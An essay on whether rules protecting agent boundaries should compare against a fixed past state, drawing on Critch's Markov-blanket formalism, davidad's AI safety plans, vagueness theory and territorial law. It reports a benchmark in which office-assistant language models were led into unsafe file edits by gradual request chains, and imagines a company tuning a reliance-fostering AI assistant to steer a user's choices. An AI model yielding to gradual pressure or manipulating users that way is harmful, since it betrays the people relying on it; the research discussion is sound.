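# Arguments for and against anchoring protected agent boundaries to a fixed past state

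## Agent boundaries and the state they are measured against

An agent boundary is whatever approximately separates the inside of a living or deciding system from its surroundings. Examples include skin, a cell membrane, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a computer network and a national border. Much of morality and law protects such boundaries, with rules against assault, trespass, invasion and some kinds of manipulation. A boundary constraint is a rule that forbids an actor from pushing another agent's boundary beyond a stated limit. An encroachment is a change to an agent's boundary that another actor causes without that agent's valid consent.

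Boundaries also change for ordinary reasons, as when children grow, people sell land, or rivers shift their banks. So a rule that protects a boundary needs some earlier state to compare with the present one. Broadly, the rule can always use the boundary as it stood at one past moment, or it can update the comparison as the boundary changes, for instance to last year's state. The same fence can count as intact under one option and badly displaced under the other.

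### Inside, boundary and outside

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a formal definition of a living system's boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language guide to his formalism, walks through the causal picture behind it. Critch splits the state of the whole world into four parts:

- The *viscera* are the inside of the system, such as a person's organs and thoughts.
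- The *active boundary* consists of those boundary features that the viscera mostly control. They work as the system's actions.
- The *passive boundary* consists of those boundary features that the environment mostly controls. They work as its perceptions.
- The *environment* is everything else.

Influence is then supposed to enter the agent through perception and leave through action. Light from a lamp reaches your eyes, which send signals to your brain, and a thought changes things in the room only through speech or movement. Critch's diagram leaves out routes that bypass perception or action. He calls it infiltration when the environment acts on the viscera or the active boundary without passing through perception, and exfiltration when the viscera act on the environment or the passive boundary without passing through action. Mind-reading would be an example of exfiltration.

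Real systems leak in both directions, so Critch asks only for an approximate separation. The guide's examples are viruses in the air, which affect people in ways they can't control, and brain waves, which spread into the fields around the head. In statistics, a "Markov blanket" is a set of variables that separates one group of variables from another, so that once you know the values in the blanket, learning those outside gives you no more information about those inside. Critch's boundary is an approximate Markov blanket with one channel in and one channel out. The guide defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket.

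The definition also requires the viscera and boundary together to carry out a decision-making process that keeps the arrangement going. A stone has a surface but makes no decisions that preserve it, so it has no boundary in this sense.

### The infiltration measure

Critch puts a number on the inward leak. Write $V_t$, $P_t$ and $E_t$ for the viscera, passive boundary and environment at time step $t$, and $O_t$, for "output", for the active boundary. (Critch's own letter is $A$, which will stand for the anchor below.) Infiltration is then

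$$\mathrm{Infil}(\varphi) = \mathrm{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\ \mathrm{Mut}_{\varphi}\big((V_{t+1}, O_{t+1});\ E_t \mid (V_t, O_t, P_t)\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a probability distribution over whole histories of the world. $\mathrm{Mut}(X;Y \mid Z)$ is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits of information about $X$ that someone who already knows $Z$ gains by learning $Y$. $\mathrm{Agg}$ is a rule for combining the values of the separate steps into one. Critch does not specify the rule but suggests an average, a discounted average or the maximum.

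Suppose an observer knows everything about the system at this moment, including what it perceives. Infiltration measures how much better the observer could predict the system's next inner state and next action by also looking at the environment. If looking at the environment doesn't improve the prediction at any step, infiltration is zero, and the outside world reaches the inside only through perception. Reading a letter adds nothing to infiltration, because by the time the mind responds, the sight of the letter is already part of $P_t$.

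The part after the vertical bar matters most for the choice of anchor, because it makes the formula take the *current* state of the system as given at each step. Suppose a manipulator got around a person's judgement in March and altered their convictions. The value for a step in April takes the person's April convictions as given, including the altered ones, and counts only what leaks in during that step. Critch's four parts also depend on the current state, since a set of functions determines the viscera, boundary and environment from the state of the world at each moment, without reference to the original boundary.

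Small leaks can therefore add up without showing in the maximum or average leak per step. A leak of 0.01 bit per step is roughly the influence of an outside coin toss that moves the probability of an internal yes-or-no event from 50 per cent to 56 per cent on heads and 44 per cent on tails. Over 10,000 steps, such a leak can carry up to 100 bits inward, enough to single out one possibility among $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

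Adding up the steps instead would show the 100 bits, but the sum would measure total change rather than distance from the starting state. If outside pressure shifts a belief on Monday and shifts it back on Tuesday, the sum grows on both days even though the belief ends where it began.

Measuring infiltration can also miss a change in the boundary's position. Critch's diagram allows the environment to act on the passive boundary, since perception depends on it. A neighbour who moves a fence acts on the boundary itself, and the move need not count as infiltration if nothing gets past the fence as it moves inward. Infiltration measures leakage through a boundary, while measuring how far the boundary has moved requires comparing its positions at two dates.

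One part of Critch's definition does cover a span of time. To capture the idea that a system makes decisions, he fits a decision rule with constant parameters to its behaviour, and he calls the rule a good fit for an interval when its combined error over that interval is small. If outside pressure slowly changed how a creature decides, its behaviour could eventually depart from the rule, and the error would rise. This comes close to a fixed point of comparison. But an observer can choose a short interval, or fit a new rule to the next one, and then the point of comparison changes along with the creature. The rule also takes the viscera as an input, so much inside a mind can change while the rule still fits.

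### Why formalise boundaries at all

The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, has the most definite use in mind for boundaries. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an exchange from February 2024, he says his ultimate goal is to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He borrows this three-way split from Garrett Cullity's *Concern, Respect, & Cooperation*. He wants to protect the boundaries of moral patients, the beings whose treatment matters morally. These are humans first and, to some degree, animals, plants, nations and institutions.

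Boundaries are attractive because one can respect them without knowing what anybody wants. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) gives the example of a bacterium, which one can respect by leaving its membrane intact, without a theory of its preferences. This matters to davidad because he wants safety criteria that people can verify in advance. In his plan for very capable AI systems, reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), the operators keep the system in a box and take from it only plans that solve bounded tasks over finite periods and verifiably meet criteria such as leaving the natural boundaries of humans intact. He agrees that respecting boundaries would not cover all of safety. Clean air and water, for example, would need their own specifications.

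A plan with a finite period has an obvious starting state, which is the boundary when the task begins. For a second task, the check could start from the boundary as it was after the first task, so that the baseline moves with every task, or every check could start from the boundary at one fixed date. Both designs fit the stated purpose, since "do no harm" doesn't specify which past state harm is measured against.

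When a reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries* asked what "piercing" a boundary means, davidad proposed a counterfactual test. An act pierces a boundary if it makes a simplified model of the world, in which the boundary holds, predict worse than it would have without the act. To isolate the boundary's share of the error, he compares this model with the best one that has the same parts but lets influences cross freely. Under this test, ordinary speech probably doesn't pierce a boundary, even when it distracts, but a sound that damages the hearer does. Destroying someone's food sources almost surely doesn't pierce one, which is one reason he wants separate rules about sustenance. Enclosing a house in concrete with the occupant inside probably does, because a model of typical humans includes their ability to walk to nearby streets. But if the occupant is already effectively a prisoner, more concrete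 causes no additional error and so no additional piercing.

*Agent membranes/boundaries* and its discussion come closest to a position on which state to measure from in the prisoner case. The test compares the world with the act to the world without it, which researchers on AI side effects call an inaction baseline. Under this test, whoever first locked the prisoner in pierced the boundary, but whoever pours the second layer of concrete does not, because the prisoner is captive either way. A rule that measured from the day before the imprisonment would instead compare the second pour with a state in which the person was free. However, Davidad was answering a question about the meaning of a word, so it would be unfair to read a theory of past states into this one example.

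### Anchor, distance and tolerance

Let $X_t$ be the state of a boundary at time $t$, and let the anchor, $A$, be the state that later states are compared with. The distance $d(X_t, A)$ is how much the two differ, and the tolerance, $\delta$, is the largest distance that the constraint allows. Under a boundary constraint, no actor may, without the agent's valid consent, bring about a state in which $d(X_t, A) > \delta$.

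A fixed anchor is one that somebody sets at one past moment and nobody updates. If that moment is time 0, then $A = X_0$ for good, and the condition to satisfy is

$$d(X_t, X_0) \le \delta \quad \text{for every later } t.$$

A moving anchor follows the boundary as it changes. In the simplest version the anchor for each year is the state of the year before, $A_t = X_{t-1}$, and the condition becomes

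$$d(X_t, X_{t-1}) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Infiltration resembles the second condition in one respect: each step starts afresh from wherever the previous step ended.

The distance alone cannot identify an encroachment, because it does not show who caused a change or whether the agent agreed to it. Critch gives the example of two paramecia, single-celled creatures that open their membranes to each other to exchange DNA. The exchange crosses a boundary, but he sees no violation because each creature opens its membrane by its own decision rule. Davidad likewise allows surgery on a patient who consents. Any workable constraint therefore has to account for cause and consent as well as distance.

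What $X_t$ should record depends on the boundary. For a fence, it is almost entirely position, and $d$ is measured in metres. For a body, position is irrelevant, since a woman who walks across town is unharmed, while a stab wound a few centimetres deep is serious. A dispute about Markov blankets bears on this choice. *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, by Abram Demski, presents an argument that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. People usually draw a Markov blanket as a fixed set of nodes in a causal diagram. An agent that reacts to its surroundings might go left or right, so no fixed set of nodes contains all of the agent and nothing else. John Wentworth replied that the blanket can be any suitable variable and need not be a set of nodes. Demski then gave the example of skin temperature and the light falling on the skin, variables that follow the skin as it moves. He withdrew the strong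 form of the argument, but noted that such variables may lose the causal structure that separates input from output.

That dispute is about locating a boundary now, and either side could go on to choose either type of anchor. It does show, I would add on Demski's behalf, 

that for anything that moves, $X_t$ has to describe the condition of the boundary and leave out its location.

Time raises a similar problem, because an anchor needs a date, or at least an order of earlier and later. Critch's formalism uses a single clock for the whole world. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad calls this clearly inadequate and prefers an order in which each event precedes the events it can causally affect. That would probably be enough for fences and bodies, since their earlier states are among the causes of their later ones.

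People also decide where some boundaries lie. A commenter on the same exchange pointed out that property rights and the sovereignty of communities depend on culture, local law and custom, and so vary widely. An observer with good instruments might be able to work out what an intact cell membrane looks like by examining the membrane itself. But the soil doesn't show where a property line ran before someone moved it twenty years ago, so anchoring the line to its earlier position requires deeds, maps or memory.

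Writers on agent boundaries seem not to have debated the choice of anchor directly. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, updated to January 2024, gathers work by Critch, davidad, Scott Garrabrant, Mark Miller and others, but none of the posts it lists is about which past state to measure from. Davidad's favourite short statement of the aim, from January 2023, is to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". The word "existing" specifies which beings he means, but not the date at which their boundaries counted as intact. The relevant arguments come from work on vagueness, property, borders, privacy and the side effects of AI systems.

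### A garden over thirty years

An invented example lets us compare the rules on the same facts. The boundary is a garden fence, $X_t$ is the width of the garden in year $t$, $d$ is the difference between two widths, and the tolerance $\delta$ is 10 cm.

| When | What happens | Cause and consent |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | The garden is 20 m wide. | |
| Years 1 to 30 | The fence moves 2 cm inward each year. | The neighbour moves it, without the owner's consent. |
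| Year 12 | The garden loses a strip 1 m wide. | The owner sells it. |
| Year 22 | The garden loses another 30 cm. | A landslip takes it. |
| Later | A survey shows that the original fence stood 1.5 m too far onto the neighbour's land. | The error was there in year 0. |

The survey moves nothing on the ground. It reveals that 1.5 m of the original 20 m had been the neighbour's from the start.

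## How a fixed anchor stops erosion by small steps

In the garden example, the neighbour moves the boundary 2 cm each year. A single move hardly seems worth a quarrel, but after 30 years the owner has lost a strip 60 cm wide. A rule with a moving anchor can permit every one of those moves. A fixed anchor limits their total, which is probably the best argument for having one.

### The sorites argument applied to a fence

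A sorites series is a run of steps, each too small to seem to matter, that leads from a clear case to its opposite. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap, because the original puzzle concerns a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time. With the fence, the argument goes like this:

1. The garden is intact when the fence stands in its original place.
2. If the garden is intact with the fence in some position, it is still intact with the fence 2 cm further in.
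3. So the garden is intact however far in the fence stands.

If we apply premise 2 thirty times, we must conclude that the garden is still intact after losing 60 cm. After a thousand applications, the fence has crossed all 20 m, and we must conclude that a garden with no width is intact.

Philosophers call a claim like premise 2 a tolerance principle. "Small-step premise" is a safer name here, since tolerance already means the distance $\delta$.

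*An Introduction to the Sorites Paradox*, by Oms and Zardini, sets out the same argument for baldness. A man with one hair is bald, and one more hair never stops a bald man being bald, so after 99,999 steps a man with 100,000 hairs is bald too. A second version has a premise that looks even harder to deny. It says only that baldness has no sharp boundary, so there is no number of hairs at which a man is bald while a man with one more is not. The same absurd conclusion follows. The logic is so simple that most proposed solutions keep it and reject the premise. In classical logic, rejecting the premise means that a single hair must make the difference somewhere.

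Watson (2026), in *Vagueness*, argues that our intuitions support the small-step premise only as a generalisation, like "dogs bark", which can be true despite exceptions. Speeds slightly different from a fast one are generally still fast, but this can't produce the paradox, which needs a premise that holds at every step. Watson is writing about what words mean, though the point also applies to rules. Moving a fence 2 cm generally leaves a garden intact. A yearly limit turns that generalisation into a permission without exceptions, because the limit is measured each year from wherever the fence then stands.

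### What each rule allows

With the tolerance still at 10 cm, the distance under the yearly comparison is 2 cm every year, so all 30 moves comply and the owner loses 60 cm. Under the fixed anchor, the distance reaches 10 cm in year 5, which still complies, and 12 cm in year 6, which doesn't.

More generally, suppose that somebody makes $n$ moves of size $\varepsilon$, each within the tolerance. The straight distance between two states can't be longer than the route between them, so

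$$d(X_n, X_0) \le \sum_{t=1}^{n} d(X_t, X_{t-1}) \le n\varepsilon.$$

If every move is in the same direction, as with the fence, the distance equals $n\varepsilon$ and grows for as long as the moves continue. Under a fixed anchor, it can never lawfully exceed $\delta$, however many or small the moves are. A neighbour who switched to moving the fence 1 cm every six months would reach the limit on the same date.

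Tightening the yearly limit slows the loss but does not stop it. To hold the loss to 10 cm over 30 years, the limit would have to be about 3.3 mm a year, and a wooden post can probably shift that far by itself. Even then, the total loss could exceed 10 cm in year 31. Checking more often makes things worse if the limit per check stays the same. A neighbour who takes the full 10 cm at each check would need 200 years to absorb the garden with yearly checks, but less than 17 with monthly checks.

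Another option is to add up the yearly measurements. Let $S_n$ be the sum of all movements so far, with the rule that $S_n \le \delta$. Since the distance from the start can't exceed the total movement, this rule also limits the distance, and the neighbour breaks it in year 6, as with the fixed anchor. The two rules can give different results when the fence moves back and forth, because every movement adds to $S_n$ even if the fence returns to where it started.

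| Rule, with a limit of 10 cm | Most the fence can move in $n$ steps | Neighbour's first violation | 6 cm in, then 6 cm back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step limit | $10n$ cm | None in 30 years | Allowed |
| Running sum | 10 cm | Year 6 | Return move forbidden |
| Fixed anchor | 10 cm | Year 6 | Allowed |

In the last column, the running sum perversely forbids the repair. Counting only inward moves would fix this, but a neighbour who had returned the strip would still have permanently used up 6 cm of the allowance. Measurement errors also add up. If the readings differ by 1 cm from one year to the next, the total passes 10 cm in year 11 even if the fence never moves.

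However, a fixed anchor lets the neighbour move the fence back and forth within the 10 cm indefinitely, which the owner could reasonably call harassment. Limiting the sum of all moves seems better when each move is a wrong in itself. A rule-maker can also let old moves count for less, as in the decaying budgets discussed later.

Neither rule protects the first 10 cm. A neighbour who knows the limit can move the fence five times, stop, and keep the strip.

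### Why the sixth move and not the fifth?

The neighbour will object that the sixth move is no worse than the fifth, since both take 2 cm and nobody looking over the garden could tell 10 cm from 12. There is indeed little special about 10 cm.

But the same complaint applies to every cut-off, and anyone who accepts it each time has to let the neighbour take the whole garden. So there can be a good reason to set a limit somewhere in a range even if there is no good reason to choose 10 cm over 12 cm.

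The main theories of vagueness fit this answer fairly well. Supervaluationists hold that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. On their view, a rule-maker who picks 10 cm is choosing one acceptable way to make "intact" precise, and can admit that others were available. Epistemicists hold that every application of a vague word is true or false, though in borderline cases nobody can know which. They could treat 10 cm as a cautious guess. Neither group accepts the small-step premise, so neither has to accept the neighbour's argument.

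The objection also assumes that the owner loses nothing in the first five moves. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post on the same family of puzzles, argues that many aims that look vague are really graded. A person who wants to avoid pain wants less of it rather than more, not just to stay below some blurry level. The post isn't about boundaries, but an owner's interest in land looks graded too. If a thousand equal moves take the whole garden, each takes a thousandth of it, and the fifth takes as much as the sixth. A sensible rule tolerates the fifth because posts lean, tape measures are imprecise and disputes are expensive, so the tolerance should be no larger than those reasons require.

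### Quinn's self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a person who harms herself by small steps. She wears a device that passes electric current through her body, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up by one setting, but never down, and each turn earns her $10,000. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so the next turn always looks worth taking, but the high settings are agonising. After 1,000 turns, or about 19 years, she has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

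Quinn advises the person to choose an acceptable stopping point and keep to it. This is hard to defend because when she reaches it she will still prefer one more turn, and the usual theory of rational choice tells people to take the option they prefer at each point. Quinn concluded that the theory needed changing.

A stopping point counted from 0 amounts to a fixed anchor with a tolerance. Quinn wasn't writing about boundaries, though, and in his case the same person collects the money and feels the pain. With the fence, the neighbour gains and the owner loses, which if anything strengthens the argument for a limit. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a summary of the case, adds that the self-torturer can compare all the settings once a week, so she can find out exactly how far she has come, as an owner with a good survey can. Knowing the distance from the anchor doesn't stop her unless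 she has also set a limit on it.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Tenenbaum and Raffman offered a solution that doesn't depend on a chosen stopping point. Their model is a project like writing a book. No particular minute of work is necessary. A writer who reads one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon will still finish, but a writer who reasons that way every time never will. They conclude that such a project imposes a requirement on the actions as a whole and gives only *permissions* at particular moments. The writer must work often enough overall, and she may go back to work now even if she would rather read. Similarly, the self-torturer's wish for a relatively painless life permits her to stop at a given setting, even if she would prefer one more turn at that moment.

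This explains how 30 moves of a fence can add up to a wrong when no single move is clearly one. But it offers too little protection because it only gives permission to stop. That permission helps the self-torturer, who wants to avoid agony, but the neighbour doesn't want to stop and can go on to make all 30 moves. To restrain someone whose interests favour continuing, a rule has to turn the requirement on the whole run of moves into a prohibition on some identifiable move. A fixed anchor with a tolerance does this.

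Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who at each stage has forgotten the earlier turns and has no reason to expect more. He seems perfectly reasonable each time he takes the money, but he ends up in agony. An inspector who knows only last year's fence line is in much the same position.

Two of their other examples show where a fixed anchor does badly. One concerns Barry, whose chronic back pain is already at a level where a self-torturer ought to have stopped. Experimenters offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, with no further offers to come. It seems fine for him to accept. So the same small step can be reasonable by itself and unreasonable as part of a series. A fixed anchor can't reflect this, because it registers only the distance. If earlier moves have used up the 10 cm, a new neighbour who needs 2 cm once, for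 a drainpipe, gets the same refusal as someone on a 30-year campaign. (The owner can still agree to it, of course.)

The other example is smoking, assuming that each cigarette carries a small and independent chance of causing cancer. No damage builds up between cigarettes, so a smoker who hasn't developed cancer is exactly as healthy as before. Similarly, a neighbour's digging might have a 1 per cent chance each year of bringing down the owner's wall. The chance of a collapse over 30 years is about 26 per cent, but the wall's distance from the anchor is zero until it falls. A rule-maker would have to add up the risks, rather than measure distance from the anchor, to guard against repeated risks like these.

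Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the usual theory of rational choice against all this. He thinks the puzzle is a sorites after all, with the small-step premise that one more turn is always worth $10,000. In his version, each turn adds 5 units of utility in money, while the pain at a setting subtracts about 1.333 raised to the power of that setting. On those numbers, the tenth turn is still worth taking but the eleventh isn't, and by about setting 15 the pain cancels the whole gain. A real person doesn't know her own utilities so exactly, but Elson argues that the premise fails somewhere even if she can't tell where.

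If he is right, then in Quinn's case the refused step is worse than the one before. The same is true of boundaries only where each loss does more damage than the last. Losing the last metre of a garden may well matter more than losing the first, but losing the sixth 2 cm strip does about as much harm as losing the fifth.

Elson also distinguishes comparative desires, such as the wish for less pain, from binary ones, which are either satisfied or not. His example of a binary desire is a shepherd who wants a cairn of 15 stones by nightfall. Each stone takes half an hour and he has ten hours, so he can idle for at most two and a half hours, and that limit isn't arbitrary. Some boundaries have a similar limit, such as a cell membrane that holds up to a certain pressure and then bursts. For these, the tolerance should be set safely below the breaking point.

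The debate remains open. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) finds that the advice to stick to a plan is incomplete, as is Tenenbaum and Raffman's account.

### Schelling fences

The self-torturer's preferences stay the same at every setting of the dial. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a worse situation, in which each step also changes the person who decides about the next one. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to commit murder. He might sensibly accept, since he would remain a pacifist and could give the money away. But a slightly less peaceful Gandhi then decides about the second pill, and an even less peaceful one decides about the third. He may have meant to stop at 95 per cent of his original reluctance, but by the time he gets there, he cares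 less about stopping.

Alexander's remedy is to choose a conspicuous point in advance and commit to defending it. He names it after the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who can't communicate often settle on whichever option stands out. Such a point is easier to defend than nearby ones because everyone can see when somebody crosses it and has less reason to ask why the line isn't slightly further along.

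The garden's original fence line, which is the anchor, makes a good Schelling fence because it is conspicuous. The edge of the tolerance, 10 cm inside that line, works poorly because nothing marks it out, which is another reason to keep the tolerance small.

When the boundary protects a mind, Gandhi's pills resemble the case of the manipulator who altered a person's convictions in March. If the encroachment changes the victim's judgement, someone else or a record made beforehand has to preserve the earlier state used as the anchor, because by April the victim may sincerely report that nothing is wrong.

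### When the standard shifts too

Contextualists about vagueness, such as Raffman, think the standard for applying a word shifts slightly with each step along a sorites series. On this view, the small-step premise seems true at every step because its meaning changes slightly each time. In the fence example, an inspector who writes "hardly moved" in year 20 would be used to a garden of 19.6 m and so would be judging by a different standard from the inspector in year 1.

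Fixing the anchor removes only part of this drift. If the rule says that the fence must not stand "substantially" inside its line of year 0, inspectors will all measure from the same place, but their idea of what is substantial can still move. The rule has to pin the tolerance too, preferably as a number, along with the method of measurement. (It must also settle what counts as the fence, which the next section takes up.)

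A fixed anchor still doesn't determine how much change is too much. Watson objects to contextualism that even an ideal jury of competent speakers, with the context held fixed, would struggle to agree on the exact step at which a word stops applying. Twelve jurors who all compare the fence with its position in year 0 could still differ over whether 8 cm or 15 cm is too much. Somebody has to choose the limit, and a fixed anchor ensures that it means the same in year 30 as in year 1.

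### Evidence on gradual pressure

The arithmetic shows what small steps can add up to, but it takes evidence to tell whether gradual pressure gets further than abrupt pressure. Two recent studies of language models are relevant, though neither compares fixed with moving anchors or deals with agent boundaries.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as office assistants that could read and edit files. The benchmark has 157 chains, which are scripted series of requests from a simulated user. Typically, a chain starts with harmless edits and a risky request follows. As controls, 22 chains contain only harmless requests. A separate model judged whether the files ended up in an unsafe state that the researchers had specified beforehand. This happened in 44.4 per cent of 1,403 judged cases, ranging from 20.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 per cent for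 Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Despite the title, this is weak evidence about gradualness. The paper reports no matched comparison in which a model received the same risky request both immediately and after a slow build-up. Chains with the risky request in the first turn did produce fewer unsafe results than those with it in turns 3 to 10, but the requests also differed between chains, which might explain the gap, and each model went through each chain only once. The risk also appears in a specific turn, whereas in a sorites series no single step looks dangerous. If a file goes from safe to unsafe in one turn, comparing it with the previous turn would catch the change as well as comparing it with the start.

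In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that drift levelled off. In one experiment, models had to rewrite a passage under fixed constraints for eight turns while new instructions conflicted more and more with those constraints. In another, models played customers with a set goal in simulated shopping and airline dialogues. At each turn, the researchers measured how much a model's next-word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, which was given the original goal. For the three open models studied, this gap fluctuated within a band instead of growing. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the dialogues reduced the average gap by 6 to 12 per cent.

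The researchers interpret this as a force that pulls a model back towards a stable level. They plotted each change in the gap against its current size and found that large gaps tended to shrink. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was about −1.05. But random variation around a constant level also gives a slope of about −1, so the fit is better evidence that drift didn't accumulate than that anything pulled it back. The estimated stable level for that model also rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, which goes against the paper's general claim. The reference wasn't a fully fixed anchor either, because GPT-4.1 also saw the conversation so far and could shift along with it.

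Even so, the result is evidence that small changes don't always add up. If the fence moved 2 cm a year in a random direction, its typical displacement after 30 years would be about $2\sqrt{30}$, or 11 cm, instead of 60. With a moving anchor, the owner would then typically lose far less land than if a neighbour gained from every move and always pushed the same way. The rewriting task did involve pressure in one direction, and the gap stayed bounded there too, but only over eight turns.

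## How a fixed anchor stops the boundary being redefined

If a rule protects whatever counts as the garden today, a neighbour who wants more of it can skip the small steps and change what counts, so that the rule no longer covers the ground he takes. This is gerrymandering, which means redrawing or redescribing a boundary so that an encroachment no longer counts as one. The word comes from politics, where a party redraws electoral districts to win more seats with the same votes.

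### Changing what counts as inside

Suppose that a rule forbids anyone except the owner to dig in the garden, and that "the garden" means the ground on the owner's side of the fence. The neighbour can get round the rule like this:

1. One night he moves the fence 3 m inward.
2. The 3 m strip is now on his side, so it is no longer part of the garden.
3. He digs it up to lay a drive.
4. An inspector asks whether anyone has dug in the garden, and the correct answer is no.

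A separate limit on moving the fence would apply to step 1. But once the fence has moved, the ban on digging no longer protects the strip, and neither does any other rule that mentions "the garden".

The same thing can happen to a mind. Suppose a rule forbids outsiders from deciding a person's conclusions for her. In year 0 she compares savings accounts herself. She then starts using an AI assistant that a company designed to encourage reliance, and by year 5 she can't choose an account without it and no longer reads its reasons. The company now argues that the assistant has become part of how she thinks, much as a notebook is part of how a forgetful man remembers. If we accept that, the company can adjust the assistant to favour its own accounts without breaking the rule, because the adjustment counts as a change in her own thinking.

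The company could cite respected philosophical work in its defence. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues cite Andy Clark's view that the boundaries Markov blankets indicate often change over time, and that a creature can have several at once. Critch's definition doesn't rule out the company's argument, because under it, what is inside the boundary depends on the current state of the world.

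### Fixing the description along with the state

Let $w_t$ be the full state of the world at time $t$, and let $f_t$ be the description in force at that time, meaning the procedure for reading off the state of the boundary from the state of the world. Then $X_t = f_t(w_t)$. A rule-maker who fixes the anchor $A$ but leaves the description open will check whether

$$d(f_t(w_t), A) \le \delta.$$

An actor can satisfy this check by leaving the boundary alone, but also by changing $f_t$ until the distance looks small. To block gerrymandering, the rule-maker has to fix the description at the same date as the state:

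$$d(f_0(w_t), f_0(w_0)) \le \delta.$$

Nobody can alter $w_0$ after time 0, and $f_0$ is recorded. The neighbour can influence only $w_t$, so he can reduce the distance only by giving the ground back. If "the garden" still means what it meant in year 0, the ground within 20 m of the house, then the strip is still garden after the fence moves, and his drive is a violation.

For the woman with the assistant, a description from year 0 would put her memory and habits of judgement inside the boundary and all software outside it. An inspector could then ask her to choose between accounts while the assistant is switched off, and compare the result with how she chose in year 0. Critch's infiltration measure would help less, even with its four parts fixed at year 0, because she reads the assistant's suggestions on a screen and anything that comes in through the eyes counts as perception.

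A drawback is that the same description would also exclude from her boundary a hearing aid or notebook that she later adopts gladly. The anchor therefore needs some way to account for her consent, and some protection against consent that the company has manipulated.

### Acting before the date

A fixed anchor protects the boundary only as it stood on the chosen date. Anything that an actor takes before then becomes part of the protected state (which may have been unjust for other reasons as well). If the anchor dates from year $s$, the boundary can lawfully end up as far from its year-0 position as

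$$d(X_s, X_0) + \delta.$$

If the neighbour moves the fence 2 cm a year and the tolerance is 10 cm, an anchor from year 0 limits his gain to 10 cm. An anchor from year 20 lets him keep the 40 cm he has already taken plus another 10 cm, so he gains 40 cm by persuading the council to use the later date. He can gain even more if the council announces the date in advance. If it says in March that it will survey every fence in June and protect whatever it finds, he has three months to move his further.

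International courts partly address this problem with the critical date, the date in a territorial dispute after which a state's acts generally no longer count in favour of its claim. The best-known statement of the rule may be in *Pulau Ligitan and Pulau Sipadan (Judgment)* (2002), in which the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, decided whether two very small islands off Borneo belonged to Indonesia or Malaysia.

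Indonesia relied mainly on an 1891 treaty between Britain and the Netherlands. Malaysia claimed a chain of transfers from the Sultan of Sulu through Spain, the United States and Britain. The Court accepted neither title, so it turned to *effectivités*, acts that show a state exercising authority over a place.

The two governments asserted conflicting claims in 1969, during talks about the seabed, and the Court took that year as the point at which the dispute crystallised. It held that it could not consider later acts unless they were a normal continuation of earlier acts and the state had not undertaken them to improve its legal position.

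Indonesia argued that nothing after September 1969 was relevant, because the two governments had exchanged letters that month promising to leave the situation alone. It complained that Malaysia had since published maps showing the islands as Malaysian and set up tourist facilities on Sipadan. Malaysia replied that the 1969 date should affect only the weight of evidence, and that a court could always consider later activity that continued something begun before the date.

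Malaysia won because of the earlier acts. These included regulating the collection of turtle eggs, starting in 1917, and building lighthouses in 1962 and 1963, according to the ICJ's case summary, *Sovereignty over Pulau Ligitan and Pulau Sipadan (Indonesia/Malaysia)*. The Court called the acts modest in number but noted that neither Indonesia nor the Netherlands had protested at the time. The judges voted sixteen to one, according to the Court's press release, *The Court finds that sovereignty over the islands of Ligitan and Sipadan* (2002).

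In the Court's sovereignty case, the critical date limited the evidence about who owned the place, whereas a fixed anchor specifies the state to restore. But the Court's way of finding the date would suit agent boundaries too. It asked when the two claims first openly conflicted, and that date is much harder for one side to manipulate afterwards than one somebody picks. In the garden example, it might be the day the owner first complained.

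However, the method protects poorly against an encroachment that nobody notices. If the owner first complains in year 20, the neighbour can point to twenty years of moving the fence without protest. The Court considered the turtle-egg evidence only because neither state had a treaty title, so an owner with a deed should do better. The rule also favours a government that foresees a dispute, since it could build a lighthouse to strengthen its claim before the other side objects. There is no sign that anyone built the lighthouses in this case for that reason.

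A party can also resist a fixed date by denying that a dispute exists. South Korea controls a group of islets that it calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. Its official position is that there is no dispute, and it has rejected three Japanese proposals to go to the ICJ. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The "Critical Date" of the Takeshima Dispute* accuses South Korea of strengthening its control in the meantime to create a fait accompli. The foundation is Japanese and hardly neutral, but South Korea does have an incentive to deny the dispute, because without a recognised one it's harder to argue that new acts come too late to count.

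### Describing the past to suit oneself

Even when everyone agrees on the date, they can disagree about what the boundary was then. Indonesia's claim to two disputed islands, for example, relied on an 1891 treaty in which Britain and the Netherlands agreed on a border that crossed the island of Sebatik, just off Borneo, along the parallel of 4°10′ north. Indonesia said the line continued out to sea, leaving the two islands on the Dutch side, while Malaysia said it stopped at Sebatik's east coast. More than a century later, nobody could change the text, but Indonesia's claim still depended on how to read it.

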